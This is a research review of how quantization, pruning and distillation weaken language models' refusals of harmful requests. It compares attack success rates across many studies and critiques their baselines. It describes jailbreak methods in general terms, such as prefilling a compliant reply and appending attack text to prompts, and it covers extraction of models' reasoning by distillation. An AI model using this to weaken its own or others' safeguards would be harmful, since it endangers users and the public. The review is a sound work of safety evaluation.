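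These results may not carry over to a model with deleted experts, such as Nvidia's 88B version of gpt-oss-120b. That model has fewer experts to choose from at every token, including the first, and it was retrained. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper that found permanent compression of mixture-of-experts models also harms safety, but I found no published attack success rate for an expert-pruned model.

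### Quantization

4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of sixteen values within its group. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and concluded that quantization consistently makes it worse. Other results are more mixed.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared several quantization formats on six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using direct requests from AdvBench. Refusal rates fell most with AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit formats that use sample text to determine how to round the weights. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while a standard measure of answer quality rose eight points. The 3B version's refusal rate fell 23 and 21 points, and Mistral 7B's fell 16 and 12. Q4_K_M,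 a 4-bit format popular on personal computers, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization shifted safety behaviour in both directions among three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B didn't change significantly on those prompts, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a harder test where the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already supplied. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either test.

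The Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

To look for the cause, Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the weights. Averaged over six attempts, these changed the ASR by about half a point for Qwen and one point for Llama. Reversing the real rounding errors moved both models' ASR in the opposite direction, and halving them roughly halved the effect on Llama. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the pattern of rounding in a particular file, and bit width alone doesn't predict it.

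That would explain why audits disagree even about the same model and format. Llama 3.2 3B in GPTQ refused direct requests 21 points less often than the original in Kadadekar's test, but Kaya's GPTQ version complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often than the original. The prompts also differed, so rounding may not be the whole reason. Potraghloo and colleagues also found a lower ASR after quantization, by 8.5 points, in the official 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE.

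Quantizing to 8 bits has less effect. Kaya found no significant change in any model's rate, though the verdicts on 3% to 10% of individual prompts flipped. A few flipped verdicts are therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model less safe.

### Pruning followed by retraining

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used the method closest to the way companies make pruned models. They removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, then retrained each pruned model on answers generated by its unpruned parent. The models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

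How often the pruned model refused requests after retraining depended on the retraining data. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B was extremely cautious, refusing 97% of the unsafe requests and 51% of 100 harmless ones. When a sixth of the retraining tokens came from a safety set of harmful and harmless requests, the pruned model returned to this behaviour and refused 59% of the harmless requests. Without that set, it refused only 50% of the unsafe requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

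A combined score would hide that change. The average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered is 73% for the parent and 72% for the model retrained without safety data.

The study tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks. It identified refusals by matching phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful. Pruning also destroyed nearly all of the models' mathematical ability, so some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been useless.

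Nvidia's recovery training for the 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model used 40 billion tokens of distillation, about 9,000 times as many as Dhoka and colleagues' longest run. Nvidia also trained the model to match its parent's probabilities for every token, which could preserve refusals better than copying written answers. But Nvidia does not name a safety category in its distillation data, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did not regain its refusals when Dhoka and colleagues retrained it without the safety set.

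Comparing a Minitron or Puzzle model with its parent under adversarial attack would settle the question, but no published comparison of this kind turned up. Testing Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B would reveal little about lost refusals. Its parent was a pretrained checkpoint, and *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* notes that the released depth-pruned model has no explicit training to follow instructions either. Puzzle is the better candidate because Nvidia applied it to chat models that Meta had already trained to refuse. The test would need to use the version from before Nvidia's own safety training, since the finished Llama-Nemotron models could have relearned whatever pruning removed.

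## Do refusals survive distillation in controlled experiments?

Distillation can weaken a student model's refusals even when every training example is harmless, and even when the examples are a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests. The clearest evidence comes from small, unpruned chat models that already refused harmful requests before distillation, so any loss must come from the training.

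### Distilling on harmless instructions

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three pairs of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. They used Dolly-15k, a public dataset of written answers to ordinary instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The students trained on 11,435 of these examples eight times, with equal weight given to the written answers and the teacher's probabilities. Training used LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing a model's weights and adjusting small matrices added to them.

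Each student was trained twice from the same starting point, once with the examples in chat format, which uses special markers to identify the speaker, and once with them in plain text. All the main tests used chat format, as a normal user would.

The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on two of the four tests, SORRY-Bench (440 harmful requests in 44 categories) and HarmBench. It also includes students trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data, with no teacher.

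| Student and test | Before | SFT, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

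Distillation in chat format made every student less safe on both tests and raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the other two, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, by 1.5 to 8.3 points. Gemma's ASR on AdvBench rose only from 0% to 4%, so a tester who used only AdvBench would have missed that the model now complied with half of the SORRY-Bench prompts.

These tests don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. For HarmBench, another model wrote five requests for each of 320 harmful goals but didn't adjust them to get past the students. The other lists also consist mostly of direct requests.

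### Is distillation itself to blame?

In three of the six rows, SFT without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation. Gemma's collapse on SORRY-Bench was just as bad without a teacher, and Qwen's results were nearly the same with either method. Distillation looks distinctly worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, though it was also a couple of points worse for Llama on SORRY-Bench.

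Even those gaps shrink when the loss changes. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with reverse KL and with a mixture of forward and reverse KL. HarmBench ASR after distillation in chat format was 26.6% and 26.4%, respectively, not far above the 22.5% for SFT. The rise to 39.8% is therefore the largest of the three, at 28 points compared with about 14 for the other two.

The comparison with SFT covers only SORRY-Bench and HarmBench because the paper's SFT figures for the other two tests appear to mix fractions with percentages. For example, the paper lists Llama's AdvBench rate after SFT in chat format as 0.04 and reports this as a fall of almost three points from 2.98%. If 0.04 means 4%, SFT made the model slightly worse.

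The distilled and fine-tuned students were all trained with many passes over harmless instructions that always get an answer. This seems to account for most of the damage to their refusals, with the teacher's probabilities adding to it in some cases.

### The effect of the chat format

Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. To test this, they gave the student and teacher different formats in some runs:

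| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | None | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain text | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain text | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

These numbers don't fit the argument well. If the student's format were the main cause, a student trained in chat format should lose many of its refusals whatever the teacher's format. But Gemma's ASR rose by only 2.3 points when the student alone used chat format, less than when neither model did. Using chat format for both models caused the 35-point increase.

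The teachers may be part of the explanation. Budathoki and colleagues introduce them as standard chat models, but a later caption describes them as fine-tuned, and their scores support that. The Llama teacher scored 30.4 for usefulness, measured by how closely its answers match reference answers. That is much closer to the 30.3 scored by a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned on Dolly in chat format than to the original model's 20.2.

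Such fine-tuning weakens refusals in large models too, raising Gemma 9B's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma teacher had gone through the same training, it had probably lost many of its refusals, and the effects would have been strongest when it was prompted in chat format. That could explain why the student's refusals weakened so much only when both models used that format. The students whose format differed from the teacher's may also have learned less, but the paper gives no usefulness scores to check this.

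One of the Llama figures looks wrong, or at least unrepresentative. After distillation in plain text, HarmBench ASR was 29.8% with one loss but 12.6% and 12.5% with the other two, almost the same as before distillation. This matters because Budathoki and colleagues use the 29.8% to rule out the possibility that plain text had an advantage simply because those students learned less from the training. They point out that this student was less useful than the one fine-tuned in chat format but gave more harmful answers. With an ASR of about 12.5%, it would have been less useful and safer, as the simple explanation predicts.

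Another of their experiments supports that explanation. They also tested the students in plain text, where the ones distilled in plain text complied with 41% to 58% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20% to 45% for the original models. Training in plain text did weaken refusals, but mostly in plain text, whereas training in chat format weakened them in both formats.

Plain-text distillation could still be worthwhile for a company that serves a model only through a chat window. It offers less protection for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model chooses the format. It also improves usefulness less than distillation in chat format. The Llama student's score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with chat format.

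Mixing the two formats partly eases the tradeoff between usefulness and safety. When half of Gemma's examples were in chat format, the student got 93% of the full gain in usefulness and 65% of the full increase in attack success rate on SORRY-Bench.

Nvidia's recovery training for pruned models resembles the plain-text runs more than the chat runs, because its data is mostly web pages, books and code. That is mildly reassuring about refusals in Puzzle models. But Nvidia trained all of the models' weights on tens of billions of tokens, while these runs used LoRA and 11,435 short examples, so the result may not hold at Nvidia's scale.

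### Skills can pass to a student without refusals

Harmless data can also give a student dangerous skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how cyberattack skills pass from teacher to student. OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained checkpoint on a teacher's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One student's training data included the teacher's exact chain of thought, while the other's included only what a customer would normally see, namely final answers, tool use and a summary of the reasoning.

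After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. The result was less clear after reinforcement learning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports only that the advantage persisted when the students could use more computation to answer. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, it persisted only at the highest level of computation tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at lower levels.

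OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The study supports this only in part, because it measures how much the exact reasoning adds to what a student can learn without it. At most levels of computation, the student did better without the exact reasoning, so it clearly learned a good deal from the visible answers. The study also measured skill rather than refusals. Its students started from a pretrained checkpoint, so they had few refusals to lose, and defensive tasks would be unlikely to teach them any.

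OpenAI also has a commercial interest in restricting distillation. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of its board, told a US Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that distillation by Chinese companies breached their terms of service, because it was meant to train competing models. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' reasoning, and the November study accompanied new defences against such extraction.

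OpenAI's interest doesn't make the results false, and the finding at lower levels of computation is more believable because it is inconvenient for the company. But O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the policy hurts customers, who pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no sign that a teacher's political censorship passes to its students through harmless data. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects. They trained American models on its answers to finance questions. The students became better at financial reasoning, but their censorship scores stayed at the level of the original American model.

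Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that released the finance models along with the study, so it too benefits from the finding. The finding is still what one would expect from the training method. A teacher answering finance questions rarely has reason to avoid a political subject, so the student has almost no examples of avoidance to copy. Refusing harmful requests is a different behaviour, but a student trained only on finance would have just as little chance to learn it.

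### Training a student on a safe teacher's answers

An obvious remedy is to include harmful requests in the distillation data and train the student on the answers of a teacher that handles them well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this for languages other than English, in which models often refuse less reliably. They gave 28,190 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset to the teacher, OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1-mini. They then used its answers to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA.

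They then tested the students on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts in ten languages, some of them absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, the last category covering nonsense and irrelevant replies. The teacher's own ASR was 3.1%, lower than that of any student. The middle column shows what happened when the students learned from all of its answers, and the last column shows a second experiment with a filtered set:

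| Student | ASR before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers made Gemma more than four times as likely to give a harmful answer. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, with harmful answer rates averaging 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Llama's increase wasn't statistically significant. Llama gave fewer safe answers after training, but mainly because more of its answers were invalid.

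The fine-tuning method doesn't explain the result, since Gemma's attack success rate was 19.8% after training that changed all of its weights. The rate also rose in larger models, by 8.4 percentage points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something in the design of Gemma models makes them unusually fragile. Gemma 2 2B also lost many refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, but among the larger models Llama 2 deteriorated most.

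### Why would safe answers make a student less safe?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the kind of answers o1-mini gave. A judge model classified only 57% of them as simple refusals. Another 33% were what the researchers call boundary answers, which are harmless but come close to a harmful subject. These included careful discussions of controversial history and responses to unsafe role-play and to multiple-choice questions about which reply is safe.

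An invented example shows how learning from such answers could raise a student's ASR. Suppose a teacher refuses 60% of the requests in a dataset and engages carefully with the other 40%, and the student can't tell which requests the teacher would refuse. The SFT loss is lowest when the student matches those proportions, so a student that refused 95% of requests before training would learn to refuse only 60%. If a fifth of its attempts to engage carefully were harmful both before and after training, its ASR would rise from 1% to 8%, even though every answer it learned from was safe.

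The filtered experiment fits this account. Training on simple refusals alone cut Llama's ASR by more than half and Qwen's by almost a third. Gemma still became less safe, but by less than before.

The filter may also have removed harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini's answers without correcting them, and if it failed as often on XSafety as on MultiJail, nearly 900 of the training answers were harmful. They suggest that distillation can amplify such flaws. Keeping only simple refusals would have removed most of the harmful answers as well as the boundary ones, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Filtering also made the dataset smaller, and a run with the same number of randomly chosen examples would have shown whether size mattered.

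Their third proposed cause, which they call the most significant, is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older abilities. Their results count against that ranking. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 4 to 9 points in all three students, and by similar amounts with and without the boundary answers. Yet two of the students were safer when trained on the filtered data, even though they forgot about as much mathematics.

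Part of the increase in ASR comes from better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. Afterwards, it gave fewer invalid answers and more unsafe ones, even though the training data contained no Swahili. The model had been harmless in that language mostly because it couldn't answer, so the rise in unsafe answers does not mean that it became less likely to refuse.

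### When a robust teacher helps

Llama and Qwen are the best counterexamples, because in the filtered experiment both became more robust after learning from a teacher with a lower attack success rate than their own. The data made the difference, since it paired harmful requests with short, unambiguous refusals. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier successes in computer vision and with English language models.

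However, a student trained only on refusals may start to refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues compared ASR and school mathematics but not over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from a general increase in refusals. This is a concern because, in Dhoka and colleagues' pruning experiment, the safety data that restored Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals also restored its over-refusal.

A student model therefore also needs boundary cases, which teach it where to stop refusing. The difficulty is getting it to learn which requests to refuse instead of just how often to refuse. OpenAI tried to solve this problem in gpt-oss by training the model to reason about a written policy. Zhang and colleagues trained their students only on o1-mini's final answers, without the reasoning that led it to refuse one request and answer another.

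### Are probabilities safer than written answers?

Zhang and colleagues originally expected logit distillation to be a better way to pass on judgements about when to refuse, because the teacher's probabilities show how close it came to refusing. They couldn't try it because OpenAI doesn't expose o1-mini's probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues cite a contrary result from *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous paper submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. By their account, it found that both logit distillation and response distillation can weaken a student's safety, and that the damage was 50% greater with logit distillation. The paper attributes this to the student becoming less certain about its next token when answering safety tests, and to drift in the meaning of its answers. The 50% figure deserves little weight on its own, because Zhang and colleagues don't specify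 how it was measured, and theirs is a second-hand summary of a paper still under review at the time.

Budathoki and colleagues' results give only weak support for a general disadvantage. Adding the teacher's probabilities to SFT in chat format made the students less safe in three of the six comparisons and very slightly safer in the other three. The SFT runs used Dolly's written answers rather than the teacher's, so the experiment doesn't directly compare logit and response distillation either.

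The content of the data probably matters more than the choice between the two methods. A teacher's probabilities contain almost no information about when to refuse if the question is about percussion instruments. For a harmful request, they could counteract a compliant example answer, as in the earlier three-word example, or train the student in how strongly to refuse. Neither Budathoki and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a teacher with intact refusals that supplies its probabilities for both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming.

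## How safe are reasoning models distilled into Llama and Qwen?

Researchers have tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill models more than any other distilled family. DeepSeek fine-tuned the six models on written answers, with no documented safety stage, and they are easy to attack. It is harder to tell how much of that weakness came from distillation, because most studies compare the distilled models with models other than their parents.

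### Six pairs on a Chinese benchmark

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom, 2025) compares each distilled model with an Instruct (chat-trained) model of the same family and size. It uses CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark with two parts. The first uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, such as discrimination or infringement of people's rights. The second consists of risky questions, most of them direct, and measures how often the model refuses and how often its answer is harmful.

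| Student | Risks recognised, Instruct → student | Questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
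| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Four of the six students were worse at recognising risks than their Instruct counterparts, and two were better. Most of the Llama 8B student's advantage came from questions about infringing people's rights, where it scored 85.1% and the Instruct model 51.0%. The China Unicom team suspects that Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data made up for a shortage of it in Llama's. If so, the difference reflects better Chinese as much as better judgement about risk. All six students were worse at recognising discrimination. The gap was widest for Qwen 7B, where the Instruct model scored 61.5% and the student 36.1%.

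Four of the six students, including the largest, gave fewer harmful answers than their Instruct counterparts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions. On that count, the Qwen 14B student gave six harmful answers and the Qwen 32B student gave four, while their Instruct counterparts gave none. A difference of four answers could easily be chance. The Qwen 1.5B student gave 33 harmful answers and its counterpart gave 73. Across all six pairs, the students gave 87 harmful answers and the Instruct models gave 155.

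A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, because it can also answer a risky question carefully. Qwen 14B Instruct refused fewer than two-thirds of the questions and still gave no harmful answers. The distilled models were somewhat less careful. On average, 50.7% of their responses counted as responsible, compared with 55.6% for the Instruct models.

The published averages also imply scores for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It recognised about 71% of the risks, a smaller share than four of its students did. But it refused about 68% of the risky questions, more than any student, and gave harmful answers to fewer than 1%. R1's final round of safety training may explain why it refused more often.

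### An Instruct model is not the "before"

Zhang and colleagues call the six Instruct models the "base models" of the students and treat the differences as effects of distillation. But only the Llama 70B student started from an Instruct model. The other five started from pretrained checkpoints. Their Instruct counterparts also came from pretrained checkpoints, but Alibaba or Meta trained them differently.

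The gap between a student and an Instruct model made from the same checkpoint therefore has two parts:

student − Instruct = (student − checkpoint) − (Instruct − checkpoint).

The first bracket is the effect of distillation, and the second is the effect of the other company's chat training. Suppose the checkpoint refuses 5% of harmful requests, the Instruct model 95% and the student 40%. Distillation has then raised the refusal rate by 35 percentage points. The student still refuses 55 points less often than the Instruct model, but distillation didn't remove those refusals, because the checkpoint it started from never had the chat training.

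Separating the two effects requires testing the checkpoint itself. The results can be hard to interpret because a pretrained checkpoint may continue a question instead of answering it, and a tester could mistake a rambling continuation for safe behaviour.

Of China Unicom's six pairs, only the Llama 70B pair compares a model before and after distillation. After distillation, the model's risk recognition fell by about five points, but it refused slightly more often and gave 16 harmful answers instead of 32. The refusals that Meta trained into the parent therefore seem to have survived distillation on direct questions in Chinese.

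Starting from Meta's Instruct weights did not make the 70B student more cautious than the 8B student, which DeepSeek trained on the same examples from a pretrained checkpoint. The 70B student refused 55.1% of the questions and the 8B student 59.4%, with similar rates of harmful answers. This is only weak evidence that students don't inherit caution through the weights, because Meta's 70B model refused less often than any other Instruct model in the study and so had less caution to pass on.

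### A repair with 50,000 samples

The China Unicom team then tried to make the whole family safer. It fine-tuned all seven R1 models, including the teacher, on about 50,000 examples and allowed the training to change every weight. Some of the examples taught safe responses on subjects such as discrimination and infringement. The rest were chains of thought, included so that the models would not lose their reasoning ability. The averages for the six students were:

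| Models | Risks recognised | Questions refused | Responsible responses | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Students as released | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Students after repair | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

With R1 included, the refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. The paper's text gives this gain as 18.39 points, but the figures in its table differ by 8.39.

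The loss of reasoning ability, which some researchers call a "safety tax", was small. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The largest drop in mathematics was 3.1 points, for the Llama 8B student. The Qwen 14B student gained 5 points on a test of difficult science questions.

The safety gains are probably somewhat overstated. The team chose its training data to correct weaknesses it had found using CHiSafetyBench, then measured the improvement with the same benchmark. Many of the largest gains were in discrimination, one of the subjects the team had targeted. The team reported no tests of jailbreaks or over-refusal, so the retrained models may be as easy to jailbreak as before, or may refuse harmless questions.

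R1 had already been through a safety training stage, yet the repair improved its risk recognition by about 20 points, more than any student's. The students' gains may therefore not come only from adding the safety stage that DeepSeek had left out of their training. All seven models may have learned from the data what counts as risky on this benchmark.

### The Llama 70B student under attack

Direct questions reveal little about how a model responds when somebody tries to get around a refusal. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) attacked 32 open-weight models from 13 families. They used five collections of test prompts, two of which together contain 56 jailbreak techniques. They also added text that imitates the start of a compliant chain of thought, either at the end of the user's prompt or at the beginning of the model's reply.

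Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, classified every response nine times, and the majority label was used. A response counted as harmful if either its chain of thought or its final answer was harmful.

R1-Distill ranked among the three most vulnerable families, along with Mistral's v0.3 models and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. This ranking uses each model's worst result on each collection, usually from an attack that inserts text at the beginning of the model's reply. Such attacks raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 35 to 41 points, but they require control over the reply, which a person running the weights has and an ordinary chat user normally doesn't. Adding the text to the end of the prompt, which any user can do, raised the average ASR by only 3 to 5 points.

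The Llama 70B student was much more vulnerable to this weaker attack than most models. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against the student and 7.9% against Meta's Instruct model.

Li and colleagues name Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the parent, while DeepSeek names Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so the baseline was not quite the right one. The scoring rule also puts the student at a disadvantage, because the judge can mark its chain of thought as harmful, and the Instruct model doesn't write a separate one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes flags reasoning that ends in a proper refusal. In a similar attack on nine reasoning models with a different set of prompts, scoring the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the average ASR from 8.5% to 11.8%. An effect of that size could account for part of the 50-point difference between the two Llama models,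 but probably not most of it.

Together with China Unicom's result, this suggests that distillation left the 70B model's direct refusals largely intact but made them easier to overcome. But the two studies used different languages, prompts and judges, so testing this pattern would require measuring both effects under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues recognise that the Qwen 14B and 32B students started from pretrained checkpoints, and they appear to use those checkpoints as the baseline. Distillation made the 32B student more resistant to the attack at the end of the prompt, but gave the Qwen 7B and 14B students little or no protection. This is roughly what one would expect, because the models they were trained from rarely refused requests, so distillation had little refusal behaviour to remove.

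They also tested a student that DeepSeek released later, in May 2025, after updating R1. It has the same architecture as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On SORRY-Bench, with stronger versions of both attacks, the results were:

| Where the attack text went | What the judge counted | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Reasoning or answer harmful | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Start of the reply | Reasoning or answer harmful | 36.5% | 37.3% |
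| Start of the reply | Final answer harmful | 17.8% | 22.5% |

The student was safer than Qwen3-8B against the attack that ordinary users can carry out, but not against the other attack. Li and colleagues treat the chat-trained Qwen3-8B as the student's parent, but according to DeepSeek's release notes, the parent is the pretrained Qwen3 8B Base. The table therefore compares two finished models, so the student's lower ASR in the first row doesn't prove that distillation made a chat model safer.

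### What collapsed in aiXamine?

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. The Llama 8B student scored 2.6 out of 100 on "adversarial robustness", compared with 56.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. They call this a robustness collapse caused by distillation.

These scores don't measure jailbreaks. The tests, AdvGLUE and a harder version of it, ask a model to classify short pieces of text after someone has altered the wording to mislead it. A typical task is to decide whether a film review is positive. The scores that do concern harmful requests fell much less:

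| Test (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Responding safely to harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The jailbreak score is the average of three tests: one uses ready-made jailbreaks, one disguises requests in codes, and one has an attacking model repeatedly rewrite its prompt. The score corresponds to an attack success rate of about 45% for the Llama model and 56% for the student. On ordinary harmful requests, the failure rate was about 3% for the Llama model and 27% for the student. The student was no more willing than the Llama model to answer harmless questions.

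The score of 2.6 suggests that the student rarely gave a usable answer. The AdvGLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 47, and a model confused by misleading wording should still be right fairly often. The score is therefore too low for the explanation that Deniz and colleagues offer. They argue that a student trained only on its teacher's text becomes overconfident, so that small changes to a question push it to the wrong answer.

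The settings may have contributed. Deniz and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens and had the models always choose the most likely next token. DeepSeek warns in its paper that this makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, and a repetitive chain of thought can use up the limit before the model answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's later Qwen3-8B student scored 65.6 on the same classification tests. That score counts at least as strongly against the overconfidence theory, since DeepSeek also trained that student on text from R1.

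Deniz and colleagues also compared the internal activations of the Llama student with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 altered texts. The average similarity was only 0.09, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. A model that another developer had distilled from Llama by a different method scored 0.83. The student therefore processes these texts very differently from Llama 3.1 8B, but distillation may not be the cause. The Llama 3.1 8B they tested responded safely 96.6% of the time, so it is almost certainly Meta's chat version, whose training the student never went through.

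The jailbreak and safety results are more useful, despite the same mismatch in baselines. Tests that specified a guard model, such as Llama Guard, used it as the judge, and the others used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Google's Gemma 3 27B gave almost the same overall scores, with a correlation of 0.985.

The teacher again did better than its students. A later version of R1 scored 97.4 for responding safely to harmful requests, compared with 83.0 for the Qwen 14B student and 73.4 for the Llama 8B student. It was only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, scoring 51.8, compared with 46.3 and 43.9 for the students. The students could hardly have learned strong resistance from R1's answers, because R1 had little of it. Deniz and colleagues tested R1 through an online service and left any filters on, so protection outside the weights may have raised R1's scores.

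### An ASR of 80%, and the effect of the baseline

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report the largest difference in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. They tested models on HADES, a collection of harmful requests about subjects such as violence, financial fraud and self-harm. The safety score was 80% for Instruct models (an ASR of 20%) and 20% for R1-Distill models (an ASR of 80%). The study covers four of the students: Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B, and Llama 8B.

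The requests are meant to be adversarial, but the published samples are plain questions without jailbreaks, so the test may measure ordinary refusals. The 80% attack success rate is also hard to reconcile with China Unicom's study, in which the same four distilled models gave harmful answers 1% to 7% of the time. The two tests differ in subject and language, and their judges may have used different criteria for harm. The search found no description of the HADES judge and no rates for individual models, so this attack success rate is the least informative, although it is the highest.

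Their toxicity test is more revealing because they report each model separately. They asked the models to continue toxic text, with system messages that told them to be offensive, and scored the output with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The share of continuations rated toxic was:

| Student | Instruct model | Student's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 35.9% | +7.9 points |
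| Qwen 7B | 63.9% | 49.2% | −14.7 points |
| Qwen 14B | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 points |
| Llama 8B | 3.8% | 54.2% | +50.4 points |

The four distilled models have fairly similar rates, between 36% and 54%, while the Instruct models range from 4% to 67%. Whether distillation looks harmful or beneficial here therefore depends mainly on which Instruct model the distilled model is compared with. The Llama result looks very bad because Meta's Instruct model resisted so well, and two of the distilled Qwen models look like improvements because Alibaba's Instruct models resisted so poorly.

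DeepSeek did not train the students from any of these Instruct models. For the two smallest students, Kini and colleagues used general Qwen2.5 models as baselines, although DeepSeek had started from checkpoints specialised in mathematics. China Unicom used the mathematical Instruct models. Two studies of the same students can therefore disagree about the effect of distillation just because they chose different baselines.

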